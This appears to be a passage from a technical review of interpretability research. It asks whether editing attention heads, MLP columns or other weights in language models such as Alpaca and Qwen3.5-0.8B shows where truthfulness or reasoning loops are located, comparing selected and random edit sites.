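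Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring where models hold facts, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, but they raise doubts about any method that edits a single layer based on one trace. Some editing methods still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to pick seven adjacent layers for each model, but cautions that the weights in those layers do not store facts in isolation.

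## Making a model truthful by editing attention heads chosen at random

Each layer that Hase and colleagues edited contains millions of weights, so there are many ways to edit it to change the model's behaviour. Attention heads are much smaller. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch re-examined a result in which editing 16 of a model's 1,024 heads made its answers more truthful, to find out whether this shows that truthfulness is located in those heads.

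### Finding the heads and shifting them

The result comes from ITI, a method introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). ITI uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For every attention head, the researcher trains a probe to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output at the last token, then selects the heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head *h*, the researcher subtracts the head's average output on false answers from its average output on true ones, and scales the difference to get a steering vector *θₕ*.

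Each head's output *oₕ* passes through its own matrix *Wₕ* before it reaches the residual stream. Adding *αθₕ* to the output of every selected head therefore shifts the stream by

*α*(*W₁θ₁* + *W₂θ₂* + … ),

where *θₕ* is zero for the heads that the researcher did not select. The shift is the same at every token that the model writes.

ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a 2023 model fine-tuned from LLaMA to follow instructions. Li and colleagues presented the method as a way to steer a model and did not claim to have found a mechanism, but a reader could easily take the result as evidence that they had.

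Wang and Veitch first strengthened the evidence that the choice of heads matters. They repeated ITI on Alpaca-7B with the 16 heads with the best probes, then with 16 random sets of 16 heads, computing the vectors in the same way and trying a range of strengths. Judge models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score was the product of the two, so a model could not score well by declining to answer every question. The selected heads scored far higher than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Li and colleagues had also found that shifting all the heads made the model no more truthful than shifting only the selected ones.

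The edit works at the chosen location and fails at random locations of the same size. This is the control a sceptic would normally ask for, and many interpretability papers would report no further tests.

### Training the best edit for a given set of heads

This control is weak because the same activations determine both which heads to edit and how to edit them. A head with an inaccurate probe also gets a poorly estimated steering vector, so editing it may fail because of the vector rather than the choice of head. To separate these explanations, Wang and Veitch compared locations by the best edit they could find at each one.

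They found these edits by training on pairs of true and false answers to the same question, with an objective called IPO that developers use to align models with human preferences. Let π₀ be the probabilities that the unedited model gives to the answers, and π those of the edited model. For a true answer *y*⁺ and a false answer *y*⁻, the edit changes their relative probability by the factor

*R* = [π(*y*⁺) / π(*y*⁻)] ÷ [π₀(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁻)].

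Training minimises (log *R* − 1/(2τ))², summed over the pairs. (The paper prints this as a maximum, but IPO minimises the square.) With τ = 0.1, the lowest of the five values tested, the target for log *R* is 5, which multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 148. With τ = 0.5 the factor is only 2.7. Because the target is finite, the objective does not reward widening the gap between the two answers beyond it, which should help preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

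The next problem was to confine the trained edit to particular heads. Let *o* be the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, stacked into one vector, and *W* the matrix that maps them to the residual stream. An ordinary rank-one edit, *W* + *ba*ᵀ, adds a multiple of *b* to the residual stream, where the heads' contributions have already been added together, so no part of *b* belongs to any one head. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced *b* with *Wb*:

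(*W* + *Wba*ᵀ)*o* = *Wo* + (*a*·*o*)(*W₁b₁* + *W₂b₂* + … + *W₃₂b₃₂*).

In this equation, each *bₕ* belongs to one head, so setting it to zero excludes that head from the edit. The equation also links the weight change to ITI, with *bₕ* replacing the steering vector *θₕ* and *a*·*o* replacing the fixed strength *α*.

This confines only *b* to the chosen head. The vector *a* still multiplies the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit nominally at one head can depend on what the other 31 compute. For a single head, training sets 128 numbers in *b* and 4,096 in *a*.

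To set an upper bound for comparison, Wang and Veitch trained the same kind of edit without restricting it to particular heads. They describe this as fine-tuning the entire model, although it changes only the attention output matrices, with one rank-one update per layer. The edit made answers almost perfectly truthful and informative, and far outperformed ITI. The earlier failure to gain anything by editing all the heads was therefore due to the limits of ITI's vectors.

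### Random heads catch up

With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as all 1,024. When Wang and Veitch trained edits at the same random sets of heads that had failed under ITI, those sets often did just as well. Without this second finding, the first would be better evidence than the original result that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

Editing sixteen heads might still be enough to induce almost any behaviour, so they also drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit at each. Five of these edits matched the ceiling, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. This suggests that roughly 200 heads in the model would work, though with a sample of 24 the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430. Even if it is 70, no single head can be *the* location of truthfulness on this evidence.

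The other 19 heads fell short, which the paper does not discuss much. Location seems to matter for how easily one can steer the model from a single head, but the probes were measuring a different kind of location.

### Why a weak edit makes a location look special

Suppose head A outputs a number that is higher on true answers than on false ones, and raising it makes the model more truthful. Raising head B's output has the same effect, but its distribution is the same for true and false answers. A probe can then distinguish true answers from false ones at A but not at B. The difference between the averages is positive at A and zero at B, apart from sampling noise, so ITI changes the model at A and barely changes it at B. A trained edit can also make the model more truthful by raising B's output. The gap between the heads under ITI reflects how well the averages revealed a useful direction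 at each one, and would appear even if both heads had the same influence on the answer.

B resembles w₃ in the three-weight model, since someone can use it to control the output whether or not it normally contributes.

More recent work on steering also finds that probes are an unreliable guide to where an edit will succeed. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared layers in three multimodal models. The best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best for probing was at 29%, 81% or 100%. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there was almost exactly zero in one setting and 0.64 in another. Probes can therefore narrow the search in some cases, but there is no known way to tell in advance which ones.

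### What the selected heads may still be special for

The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of answers. A model can rank a true answer above a false one and still write neither, if both are unlikely. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it writes, but caution that their results are not rigorous evidence even for this.

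Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, report a larger comparison of multiple-choice scores. In three other models, they selected 3% of the heads and trained a fixed vector for each. They selected the heads at random, with ITI's probes, or by their own method, which first trains a scaling factor for every head and keeps the heads whose factors grow largest. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first.

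| Model | No edit | ITI | Trained, random heads | Trained, probe-selected heads | Trained, LoFiT heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that selecting the right heads matters, and random heads did score lowest of the three trained sets in every model. But random heads still achieved 94%, 63% and 92% of the gain from probe-selected heads and beat ITI by a wide margin, so the editing method mattered more than the choice of heads.

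Yin and colleagues use constant vectors, so their edits at random heads cannot use information from the rest of the layer. The edits still worked, which helps with the question left open by Wang and Veitch's method. On a test of reasoning about family relationships, random heads outperformed probe-selected ones in all three models, though this is less surprising because ITI's probes were designed for truthfulness. Heads selected for the wrong task could do worse than random ones on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the selection picks up something specific to the task.

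Better head selection also improves ITI. *REAL* (2025) reports that a new way of choosing heads produced an average relative gain of 20% in truthfulness across eight models. This is a gain in steering, so it doesn't settle where the mechanism behind truthfulness is located.

### The objection that training writes in new behaviour

One could object that if trained edits can install truthfulness almost anywhere, their success at a random head is no evidence of where the unedited model's truthfulness came from. On this view, ITI is the fairer test because it moves activations only along a direction in which they already differ between true and false answers.

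The premise is probably right, but it also counts against the original inference. Success at a location is evidence that the behaviour resides there only if success would be less likely elsewhere. If a trained edit works about equally well at the heads the probes selected and at random ones, its success provides no evidence either way about any of them. Wang and Veitch claim no more than this. They do not show that truthfulness is spread throughout the model, and the 16 selected heads could still be part of the mechanism. ITI's failure at a random head may only mean that the averages produced a bad vector.

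Experiments on unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model, test the objection more directly, because the behaviour is already present and researchers can plant the knowledge themselves, so they know where it is. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, facts about fictitious authors by training only a random 10% of the MLP neurons' output columns. They then tried to remove the facts by training either the same columns or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, results for the two sets of columns never differed significantly, with every p-value above 0.3.

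Training on the model's final answers might be too indirect to benefit from the right location, so Lee and colleagues also trained each layer's MLP outputs to match those of a model that had never learned the facts. Editing the wrong columns could reproduce these outputs about as well as editing the right ones. So even when the true location is known, an edit elsewhere can remove the behaviour about as well, presumably by adding something that cancels it.

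Where an edit is made may still affect whether it lasts. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks to recover the information often succeeded. A simple method that changed the right weights resisted these attacks much better. Two edits that work equally well on ordinary questions can therefore differ in whether they erase the stored information or only mask it. Wang and Veitch did not try to undo their edits, so nobody knows whether truthfulness produced by editing a random head would be easier to reverse.

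### Later controls and what remains untested

Wang and Veitch studied one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model, and their training and test questions came from the same benchmark. The edits could therefore have made the model's answers resemble TruthfulQA's preferred answers without making it more truthful in general. Wang and Veitch also edited only attention heads. Yin and colleagues' results partly extend the finding to other models, but they tested random heads only on multiple-choice questions. The full experiment involves training edits at random heads and scoring freely written answers, and no published work appears to have repeated it on another model or behaviour. The random control would also suit other kinds of target, such as the individual weights that researchers edit to stop a small model's reasoning loops.

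The weaker control is still in use. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) steered between 1 and 12 heads in models that answer questions about images, found that random heads did not give the same gains, and attributed the gains to "specific, causally relevant heads". That fairly describes how this edit behaves, but whether an edit trained at the random heads would have matched it is an open question.

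*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared selected components with random sets of equal size when removing hazardous knowledge. The selected components did much better when the sets were small or medium-sized, but the gap often narrowed as the sets grew. The paper attributes this to large random sets being more likely to include relevant components by chance. That would not easily explain how 5 of 24 heads, each edited alone, made Alpaca truthful, unless a large share of its heads are relevant.

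Even with a fixed edit, selected heads do not always outperform random ones. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied heads in the model Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to the relevant part of an image. They selected 100 heads in each of twelve ways and compared each set with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. To measure steering, they forced the heads to attend to one of four photos and recorded how much more likely the right answer was when that photo was the right one rather than a wrong one. None of the twelve sets steered significantly better than its random counterparts, and in one case the scores were 0.148 and 0.147.

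Preventing that same set from attending to the image at all lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.126, while masking random sets had almost no effect. The test of necessity therefore distinguished the selected heads from random ones, which the test of sufficiency had not done. Kadir and Sonntag also found that the steering scores of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a study that draws only one can make its selected heads look special or useless by chance. Wang and Veitch avoided this problem by drawing 16 random sets, but they did not ablate the heads that the probes had selected. It is still unknown whether Alpaca needs those heads when it answers truthfully without an edit.

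## Stopping a small model's reasoning loops with edits that barely overlap

Most of the evidence about Alpaca comes from one study and one way of building edits. Qwen3.5-0.8B allows a broader comparison, because several researchers have used different methods to change the same behaviour in it. It is an open model with 873 million weights that can write out its reasoning before it answers. In this thinking mode, it often repeats lines such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reach the limit of 32,768 tokens.

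*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stopped most of these loops by changing 131,072 of the small model's weights, or about 0.016%. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33.1%. Within weeks, other researchers produced large gains by changing almost entirely different weights.

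### How Astra found its edit

In what Takehi and colleagues call weight-space programming, a language model works out what parts of a network compute and rewrites the weights itself, without gradients or a training loop. They asked Astra to make Qwen better at mathematics and mentioned looping as a possible problem. Astra had a Python session with Qwen's weights loaded and could run up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of problems or texts.

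Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the summary of the work suggests Astra repaired Qwen just by looking at its weights. Astra read raw weights without tools in some of the other experiments, on networks with at most 172,000 weights, but for Qwen it wrote programs and ran the model. The case for a fault in Qwen's weights therefore depends on Astra's measurements and tests, not on a faulty computation it read directly from the weights.

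The tests mattered to the result. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) relays scores from searches with smaller budgets of 10 and 25 forward passes. In these, 87.2% and 86.4% of answers still reached the limit, and accuracy was only 12.3% and 14.1%.

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructed the successful search from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It averaged the residual stream over the looping texts, subtracted the average over the productive ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get the loop direction *u*. Finding *u* took 15 minutes, and deciding which weights to change and by how much took about eight hours.

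### Reversing the loop direction

Astra edited the MLP output matrices in layers 15 and 19. Each matrix has 3,584 columns, one per neuron, and each column has 1,024 entries. For a column *w*, the number *u*ᵀ*w* is the amount that the neuron writes along *u* per unit of activation. The edit subtracts a multiple of that part:

*w′* = *w* − α(*u*ᵀ*w*)*u*.

Because *u* has length 1, multiplying both sides by *u*ᵀ gives

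*u*ᵀ*w′* = (1 − α)*u*ᵀ*w*.

Setting α = 1 would remove the component that the neuron writes along *u*. Astra used α = 6, which multiplies that component by −5 and leaves whatever the neuron writes at right angles to *u* unchanged. If *u* is (1, 0), for example, the column (3, 4) becomes (−15, 4). A neuron that pushed the residual stream towards looping now pushes it away from looping five times as hard.

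Astra applied this to 64 columns in each of the two layers, choosing the ones that wrote the most along *u* on looping text. For those columns the edit is

*W′* = *W* − 6*uu*ᵀ*W*,

and 64 × 1,024 × 2 gives the 131,072 weights. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found this form in the published checkpoint by comparing it with the original. Novaknown describes the edit as preventing the layers from writing the pattern, but that would be α = 1.

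The logs record how Astra arrived at 6. Each edit's score below comes from a fresh batch of training problems, so small differences between the scores mean little.

| α | Columns edited in each layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | about 9% |
| 1 | all 3,584 | 33% |
| 2 | all 3,584 | 43% |
| 3 | all 3,584 | 48% |
| 6 | 64 | 55% |

Removing what the layers write along *u* ablates that part of their output, so the second row is the best evidence here that these layers contribute to looping in the unedited model. This removal accounts for 24 of the 39 points that Astra gained with α = 3 on every column. The other 15 come from pushing in the opposite direction, which is not part of the original computation. In that respect, the final edit is like setting w₃ to −2 in the three-weight model.

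As a control, Astra replaced *u* with a random direction, which gave only 12.5%. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of this kind would stop the loops. But Astra did not optimise the random direction, and edits at randomly chosen heads in Alpaca also looked useless until Wang and Veitch trained them. Other directions might therefore work if someone searched for them, and so might edits to other parts of the model.

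### Edits in other places

Barry kept Astra's layers and asked how few columns would be enough. Every edited column changes by a multiple of *u*, so the edit adds (*v*·*h*)*u* to the residual stream, where *h* is the list of neuron activations and *v* holds one number per column. In Astra's edit that number is −6*u*ᵀ*w*. Barry instead chose *v* by linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest solution to a set of linear constraints. The program minimises the sum of the absolute values in *v*, subject to

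*v*·*h* ≤ −δ at looping tokens, and |*v*·*h*| ≤ ε at productive tokens.

The edit must push looping tokens away from *u* by at least δ and move productive tokens by no more than ε. In practice, no *v* satisfies every constraint, so the program penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Minimising absolute values tends to set most entries to exactly zero, so the solution determines which columns to edit as well as how strongly to edit them. Barry kept the eight most effective columns in each layer and solved the problem again using only those.

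Syed used ordinary gradient training on a very small number of Qwen's weights. To make the training data, Syed had Qwen answer problems from the MATH training set with thinking switched off, kept 7,111 correct answers, and rewrote them as completed thinking traces. Syed then summed the size of each weight's gradient over this data and trained only the weights with the largest totals, from 140 to 139,750 of them. Fifty examples and about two minutes of training on one GPU were enough to get most of the effect.

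Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the original kind of experiment in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, with Astra as the editor and 50 forward passes per search. Three separate searches for a better mathematics score all led to the MLP output matrix in layer 23, the model's last layer, but produced very different edits, one of which changed a single column.

Two evaluation protocols are in use, and their scores can't be compared directly. The long protocol, from Takehi and colleagues, allows 32,768 tokens and applies a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. Syed's short protocol allows 4,096 tokens without the penalty. The unedited model scores about 7% or 8% under the long protocol and 15.4% under the short one. Hu and colleagues measured a baseline of 8.35% in their own evaluation.

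| Edit | Place | Weights changed | Form | MATH-500 accuracy | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | MLP output, layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | Rank-one, 64 columns per layer | 7.9% to 48.1% | Long |
| Barry, Astra's direction | MLP output, layers 15 and 19 | 16,291 | Rank-one, 8 columns per layer | 7.0% to 51.7% | Long |
| Barry, own direction | MLP output, layers 15 and 19 | 16,271 | Rank-one, 8 columns per layer | 7.0% to 47.8% | Long |
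| Syed, smallest | Chosen by gradient, mostly layers 0 to 2 | 140 | Trained weights | 15.4% to 39.0% | Short |
| Syed, medium | Chosen by gradient, mostly layers 0 to 2 | 1,398 | Trained weights | 15.4% to 42.9% | Short |
| Syed, largest | Chosen by gradient | 139,750 | Trained weights | 15.4% to 45.5% | Short |
| Syed, random control | Random positions | 1,398 | Trained weights | 15.4% to 16.3% | Short |
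| Syed, random control | Random positions | 139,750 | Trained weights | 15.4% to 43.4% | Short |
| Hu and colleagues, first search | MLP output, layer 23 | 1,023 | One column | 8.35% to 37.80% | Own |
| Hu and colleagues, second search | MLP output, layer 23 | 1,037,572 | Rank-one | Up 5.00 points | Own |
| Hu and colleagues, third search | MLP output, layer 23 | 1,981,083 | Over half of the matrix | Up 27.30 points | Own |

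Barry's own direction, which came from the model's real traces after a simple program had labelled them as looping or productive, did nearly as well as Astra's. Barry's edits also show that Astra changed many more weights than necessary. However, 56 of Astra's 64 columns in each layer may not be removable without adjusting the rest, because the linear program also changed the strength of each column it kept.

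Only 58 of the 139,750 weights in Syed's largest edit are among those that Astra changed. Two sets of these sizes, drawn at random from the whole model, would share about 21. Syed also trained an edit confined to four columns in layers 0 to 2, described below, which shares no weights with Astra's edit or with any of the three edits in layer 23. The model therefore has at least three disjoint sets of weights that can each be edited alone to produce a large gain.

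The success of the random controls depends heavily on the size of the edit. At 1,398 weights, success depends almost entirely on which positions are chosen, and a researcher who ran only that control could reasonably conclude that the looping originates in the selected weights. At 139,750 weights, random positions work almost as well as selected ones. Syed did not test sizes in between, so nobody knows at what size random positions begin to work. Astra's edit is about as large as the successful random one, so we can infer little from its size alone about whether its positions are special, although Astra, unlike Syed, did not use gradient training to set the values.

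### A constant push in the first three layers

Of the 1,398 weights in Syed's medium edit, 888 are in four columns of the attention output matrices in layers 0, 1 and 2. Each column multiplies one incoming number, or channel. The four channels that feed these columns are the most nearly constant in their layers. The one in layer 2 has an average of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067.

If a channel stays close to its average μ, changing its column by Δ adds nearly the same vector, μΔ, at every token. Many networks have bias weights that add a constant to a layer's output, but Qwen3.5's linear layers have none. Syed argues that training made nearly constant channels act as a substitute, because the examples required the same general change everywhere, to finish sooner, and editing these channels is the easiest way to add a constant vector.

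To check this, Syed trained the four columns from scratch, then added the three corresponding fixed vectors (one per layer) to the unedited model without changing any weights. On the first 96 MATH-500 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5%, the model with edited columns 42.7%, and the model with the added vectors 45.8%. The vectors did not fully reproduce the edit, since the model finished its thinking on 57 problems with the vectors and 69 with the edited columns. Still, most of the edit's effect amounts to that of a steering vector of fixed strength.

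The position of the vectors also matters. When Syed wrote all three into a single column in layer 0, accuracy was only about 21%, and training four random columns in the same matrices gave about 20%.

The whole 1,398-weight edit let the model finish its thinking on about 340 of the 500 problems. The 888 weights in the four columns, applied alone, did so on about 60, and the remaining 510 on about 65. The two parts behave much like the active weights in the three-weight model at threshold 2, where neither reaches the threshold without the other. Yet the four columns are enough by themselves if Syed trains them from scratch, which gives 45.8% and 44.0% in two runs. Whether the other 510 weights count as necessary therefore depends on whether the rest of the edit may change to compensate for their absence.

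### Signs that the edits take different routes

Edits to different weights could still act on the same later computation. Syed compared the medium edit with Astra's in several ways to test whether these two did.

The first comparison was of the directions in which the edits push. Three of the four columns in Syed's edit write vectors whose cosine with *u* is at most 0.05 in size, and the fourth reaches 0.10, so all four vectors are nearly at right angles to *u*. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are almost always close to right angles. The layers between 0 and 15 could also turn a vector added in layer 0 into a push along *u*.

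On looping text, the residual stream's cosine with *u* is about 0.21 at layer 15 and 0.25 at layer 19. Astra's edit lowers these values to 0.065 and 0.099, but Syed's edit leaves both almost unchanged, so it does not work by suppressing the loop direction while a loop is under way. Syed's edit could still keep the model from entering the loop, in which case the stream might never move far along *u*. Recordings of loops that have already happened would not show this.

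Syed's edit adds nearly the same vector at every token, whereas the effect of Astra's depends on the activity of the 64 neurons in each layer. These neurons write 40% to 56% more along *u* on looping traces than on traces that finish, so Astra's correction is larger during a loop.

The two edits' effects on the model's answers differ most clearly when the token limit changes. Syed ran both edits under the long protocol and counted an answer as correct only if the model had finished its thinking. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the medium edit scores 39.5% and Astra's scores 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scores higher, at 52.1% compared with 45.7%. The result is similar under the short protocol at 4,096 tokens, where Astra's edit scores about 19%.

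| Edit, long protocol | Answers with finished thinking | Correct when finished | Overall accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Syed, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra plus Syed's 139,750 weights at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

With Astra's edit, the model still reasons at length and often runs out of tokens, while with Syed's it usually finishes early but makes more mistakes. Comparing only the headline gains would miss this difference. Two edits that produced the same behaviour through the same mechanism would be unlikely to fail in such different ways.

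Adding Syed's largest gradient edit at half strength to Astra's edit gives 62.2%, ten points above Astra's edit alone. Syed's half-strength edit alone scores 46.7%. Adding it to Astra's at full strength gives only 49.7%, with a median answer of 1,068 tokens, so the benefit does not simply come from making a stronger edit. Syed chose half strength from three values using MATH-500 itself, so 62.2% may be slightly too high, but the quarter-strength combination also reached 59.8%. At 4,096 tokens, adding Astra's edit to Syed's medium one brought no gain.

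Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the constant push makes the model stop when it is done. The combination is good evidence that the edits do different things, but weaker evidence for Syed's account of what each one does, since a model may reason better just because it repeats itself less.

The effects also differ outside mathematics. Astra's edit raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 21.0% to 62.3%. The 1,023-weight edit from Hu and colleagues, which had a somewhat smaller effect on mathematics, raised it only from 21.40% to 33.58%. But it also raised the score on SciBench, a set of science problems, from 1.38% to 21.48%, while an edit that Astra made specifically for SciBench reached 18.49%. Gains on such different tests are easier to explain by the removal of a general obstacle than by added mathematical skill.

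### Recovering most of the gain without an edit

Qwen's developers ship the model with thinking off by default, and warn in its documentation that it is prone to loops when thinking is on. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) tested leaving thinking off. Under the long protocol, their unedited model scored 7.6% on MATH-500 and their copy of Astra's edit scored 51.7%. Switching thinking off in the unedited model raised its score to 48.6%, which recovered 93% of the edit's gain. Doing so also recovered 82% of the gain on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 56% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

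Other changes to how the model generates text also helped. Raising the temperature, which makes token choice more random, brought MATH-500 accuracy to 17.6%. Cutting the thinking off after 8,192 tokens and making the model answer gave 33.4%, and increasing the probability of the token that ends the thinking gave 39.6%.

These figures suggest that the edit lets the model give answers it could already produce, but equal accuracy does not prove this, because the edited model might solve some new problems and fail some it used to solve. Yang and colleagues designed the beyond-reach test to check which problems each version can solve.

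1. They pick the problems on which all four answers from the unedited model run to the limit. MATH-500 has 426 of them.
2. They sample the unedited model 32 times on each problem, using eight changes to how it generates text, with four samples for each. The problems that it solves at least once form its decoding reach.
3. They give each model under comparison 32 samples of its own on these problems and count how many it solves outside that reach. Since a model that finishes more answers has more chances, they also match the number of finished samples.

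The decoding reach contained 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers to the 426 problems, counting four samples on each. The edited model solved 36 of the 101 problems outside the reach with 32 samples, while the unedited model solved 55 with 32 further samples and thinking off. After matching for finished samples, the edited model solved 21 fewer problems than the unedited model (95% interval 9 to 33). On GSM8K, it solved 18 fewer.

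To check whether the test can detect new ability, Yang and colleagues also trained copies of the small model on correct solutions from a much larger one. The test detected added ability in these copies on GSM8K but not on MATH-500, where even they did no better than the unedited model with thinking off. The MATH-500 result therefore does not rule out a modest addition from Astra's edit. The GSM8K result is stronger evidence, because the test detected the ability added by training but found no such addition from Astra's edit.

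The edit's one remaining advantage is single-answer accuracy, where it beats the best alternative by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.3 on GSM8K when answers that reach the token limit count as wrong. But the edited model uses far more tokens. Taking the most common answer from four thinking-off samples, each limited to 8,192 tokens, scored 56.1% on MATH-500 and used fewer tokens than one answer from the edited model. This approach did not match the edited model on the MMLU-Pro questions.

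Takehi and colleagues similarly write that fixing loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, accuracy rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, a gain Astra described as not established. Syed found that with thinking off, when Qwen seldom loops, the edited model scored 37.2% and the unedited one 41.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

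### A fault in the weights or a push on the activations

The original post says that Astra "identifies an issue in its weights" and fixes it. In a later reply to critics, quoted by Novaknown, the team says that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights". The reply is fair on one point, since avoiding the conditions in which a fault appears does not mean there is no fault. A user who wants the model to reason at length still has one that loops.

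Astra's result does not show that the fault is in the weights it changed. If repairing the model were enough to locate the fault, Syed's result would place it in layers 0 to 2, Hu and colleagues' in layer 23, and the random edit at 139,750 random positions. Yang and colleagues also gave the task to two other AI agents, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and both found different edits again, which raised accuracy by 35.1 and 25.7 points.

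In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026), ZhiW and three colleagues at UC San Diego argue that Astra's edit is a case of activation steering. The algebra supports this, because adding (*v*·*h*)*u* to the activations without changing the weights gives the same output. They call *v*, which determines how much of *u* is added, a sensing vector, and report that training it while keeping *u* fixed improves on Astra's edit. Barry also found that a steering vector has the same effect. So neither the particular columns nor their original contents seem essential to the effect.

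But the same is true at α = 1, when the edit only deletes something the layer used to write. Describing the edit as steering explains how it works but leaves open what it acts against. Evidence that the original columns cause looping by writing along *u* would support the description "an issue in its weights", and the deletion test provides some of that evidence.

A direction that steers well may not represent the thing it is named after. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers language models for four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. Although these experiments did not involve Qwen's loops, they are a reason for caution about an edit that multiplies a neuron's output by −5, because a large push along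 *u* could have effects that naturally occurring amounts of *u* do not.

The direction's effectiveness also depends on the texts used to construct it. ZhiW found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real traces. Yang and colleagues built an otherwise similar edit from real traces and reached only 27.4% on MATH-500. If *u* were simply the model's own looping signal, one might expect real loops to be the best place to find it. But the two texts in an invented pair differ in little except repetition, so the gap may only reflect a cleaner measurement. Barry's 47.8% also shows that a direction from real traces can work well with carefully chosen strengths.

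### What is known about why the model loops

A short token limit does not cause the model's loops. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 81,920 tokens, the model finished only one of the 454 answers that had reached the old limit, and accuracy rose from 9.4% to 9.6%.

The unedited model also seems able to detect when an answer is complete. Syed gave it reasoning that the edited model had finished, and in 94% of the traces it assigned the closing token a probability above one half at the point where the thinking ended. On looping text, the edited model was on average less likely than the unedited one to produce the closing token, so the edit does not work by making the model quicker to stop at every point. Syed concludes that the unedited model fails to reach a point where stopping is appropriate, and that the edit changes the reasoning before that point.

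Loops may also differ between subjects. Yang and colleagues found that a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random, ended 97.9% of the loops on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but only 13.9% of those on MATH-500. Syed, like Yang and colleagues, cites work by Pipis and colleagues that traces looping in reasoning models to errors in learning, a problem that a higher temperature reduces but does not cure. That work concerns how training produces models that loop, and does not identify the components that keep a particular loop going.

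The neurons that Astra edited could plausibly play part of that role. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration, shows that the push from the edit is about two to four times larger inside loops than elsewhere in the same run. When both models read the same looping text, 15.9% of the repeated tokens fall below 90% probability in the edited model, compared with 0.4% in the original. This suggests that the edit makes the next repeated token less certain, so sampling can pick a different one. But TabbyML recorded only four loops and one control, and labels the result "correlation, not proof". Some increase inside loops was also to be expected, because Astra chose these neurons for writing the most along *u* in looping text.

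Deleting *u* from every column in layers 15 and 19 raised accuracy to 33%, much lower than the stronger pushes achieved. Other layers may also write *u*, or the loops may have causes unrelated to *u*. Removing that direction from the residual stream at every layer would help distinguish these explanations. Adding naturally occurring amounts of it to productive reasoning would test whether it can start a loop.

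## Adding a skill by changing a small share of the weights

Astra's edit to Qwen mostly released answers that the model could already produce. To give a model a skill it has not shown before, developers usually fine-tune it, which can change almost every weight. Since 2023, researchers have found cases where a small part of that change is enough to produce the whole skill. They have also found that many other parts of the same model can be trained to do the same job, so a part that is enough to produce the skill may not be its mechanism.

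### Copying a skill out of a fine-tuned model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for new skills with a method they call grafting. Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the weights after it. A mask γ holds a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight. The grafted model is

θ₀ + γ ⊙ (θ₁ − θ₀),

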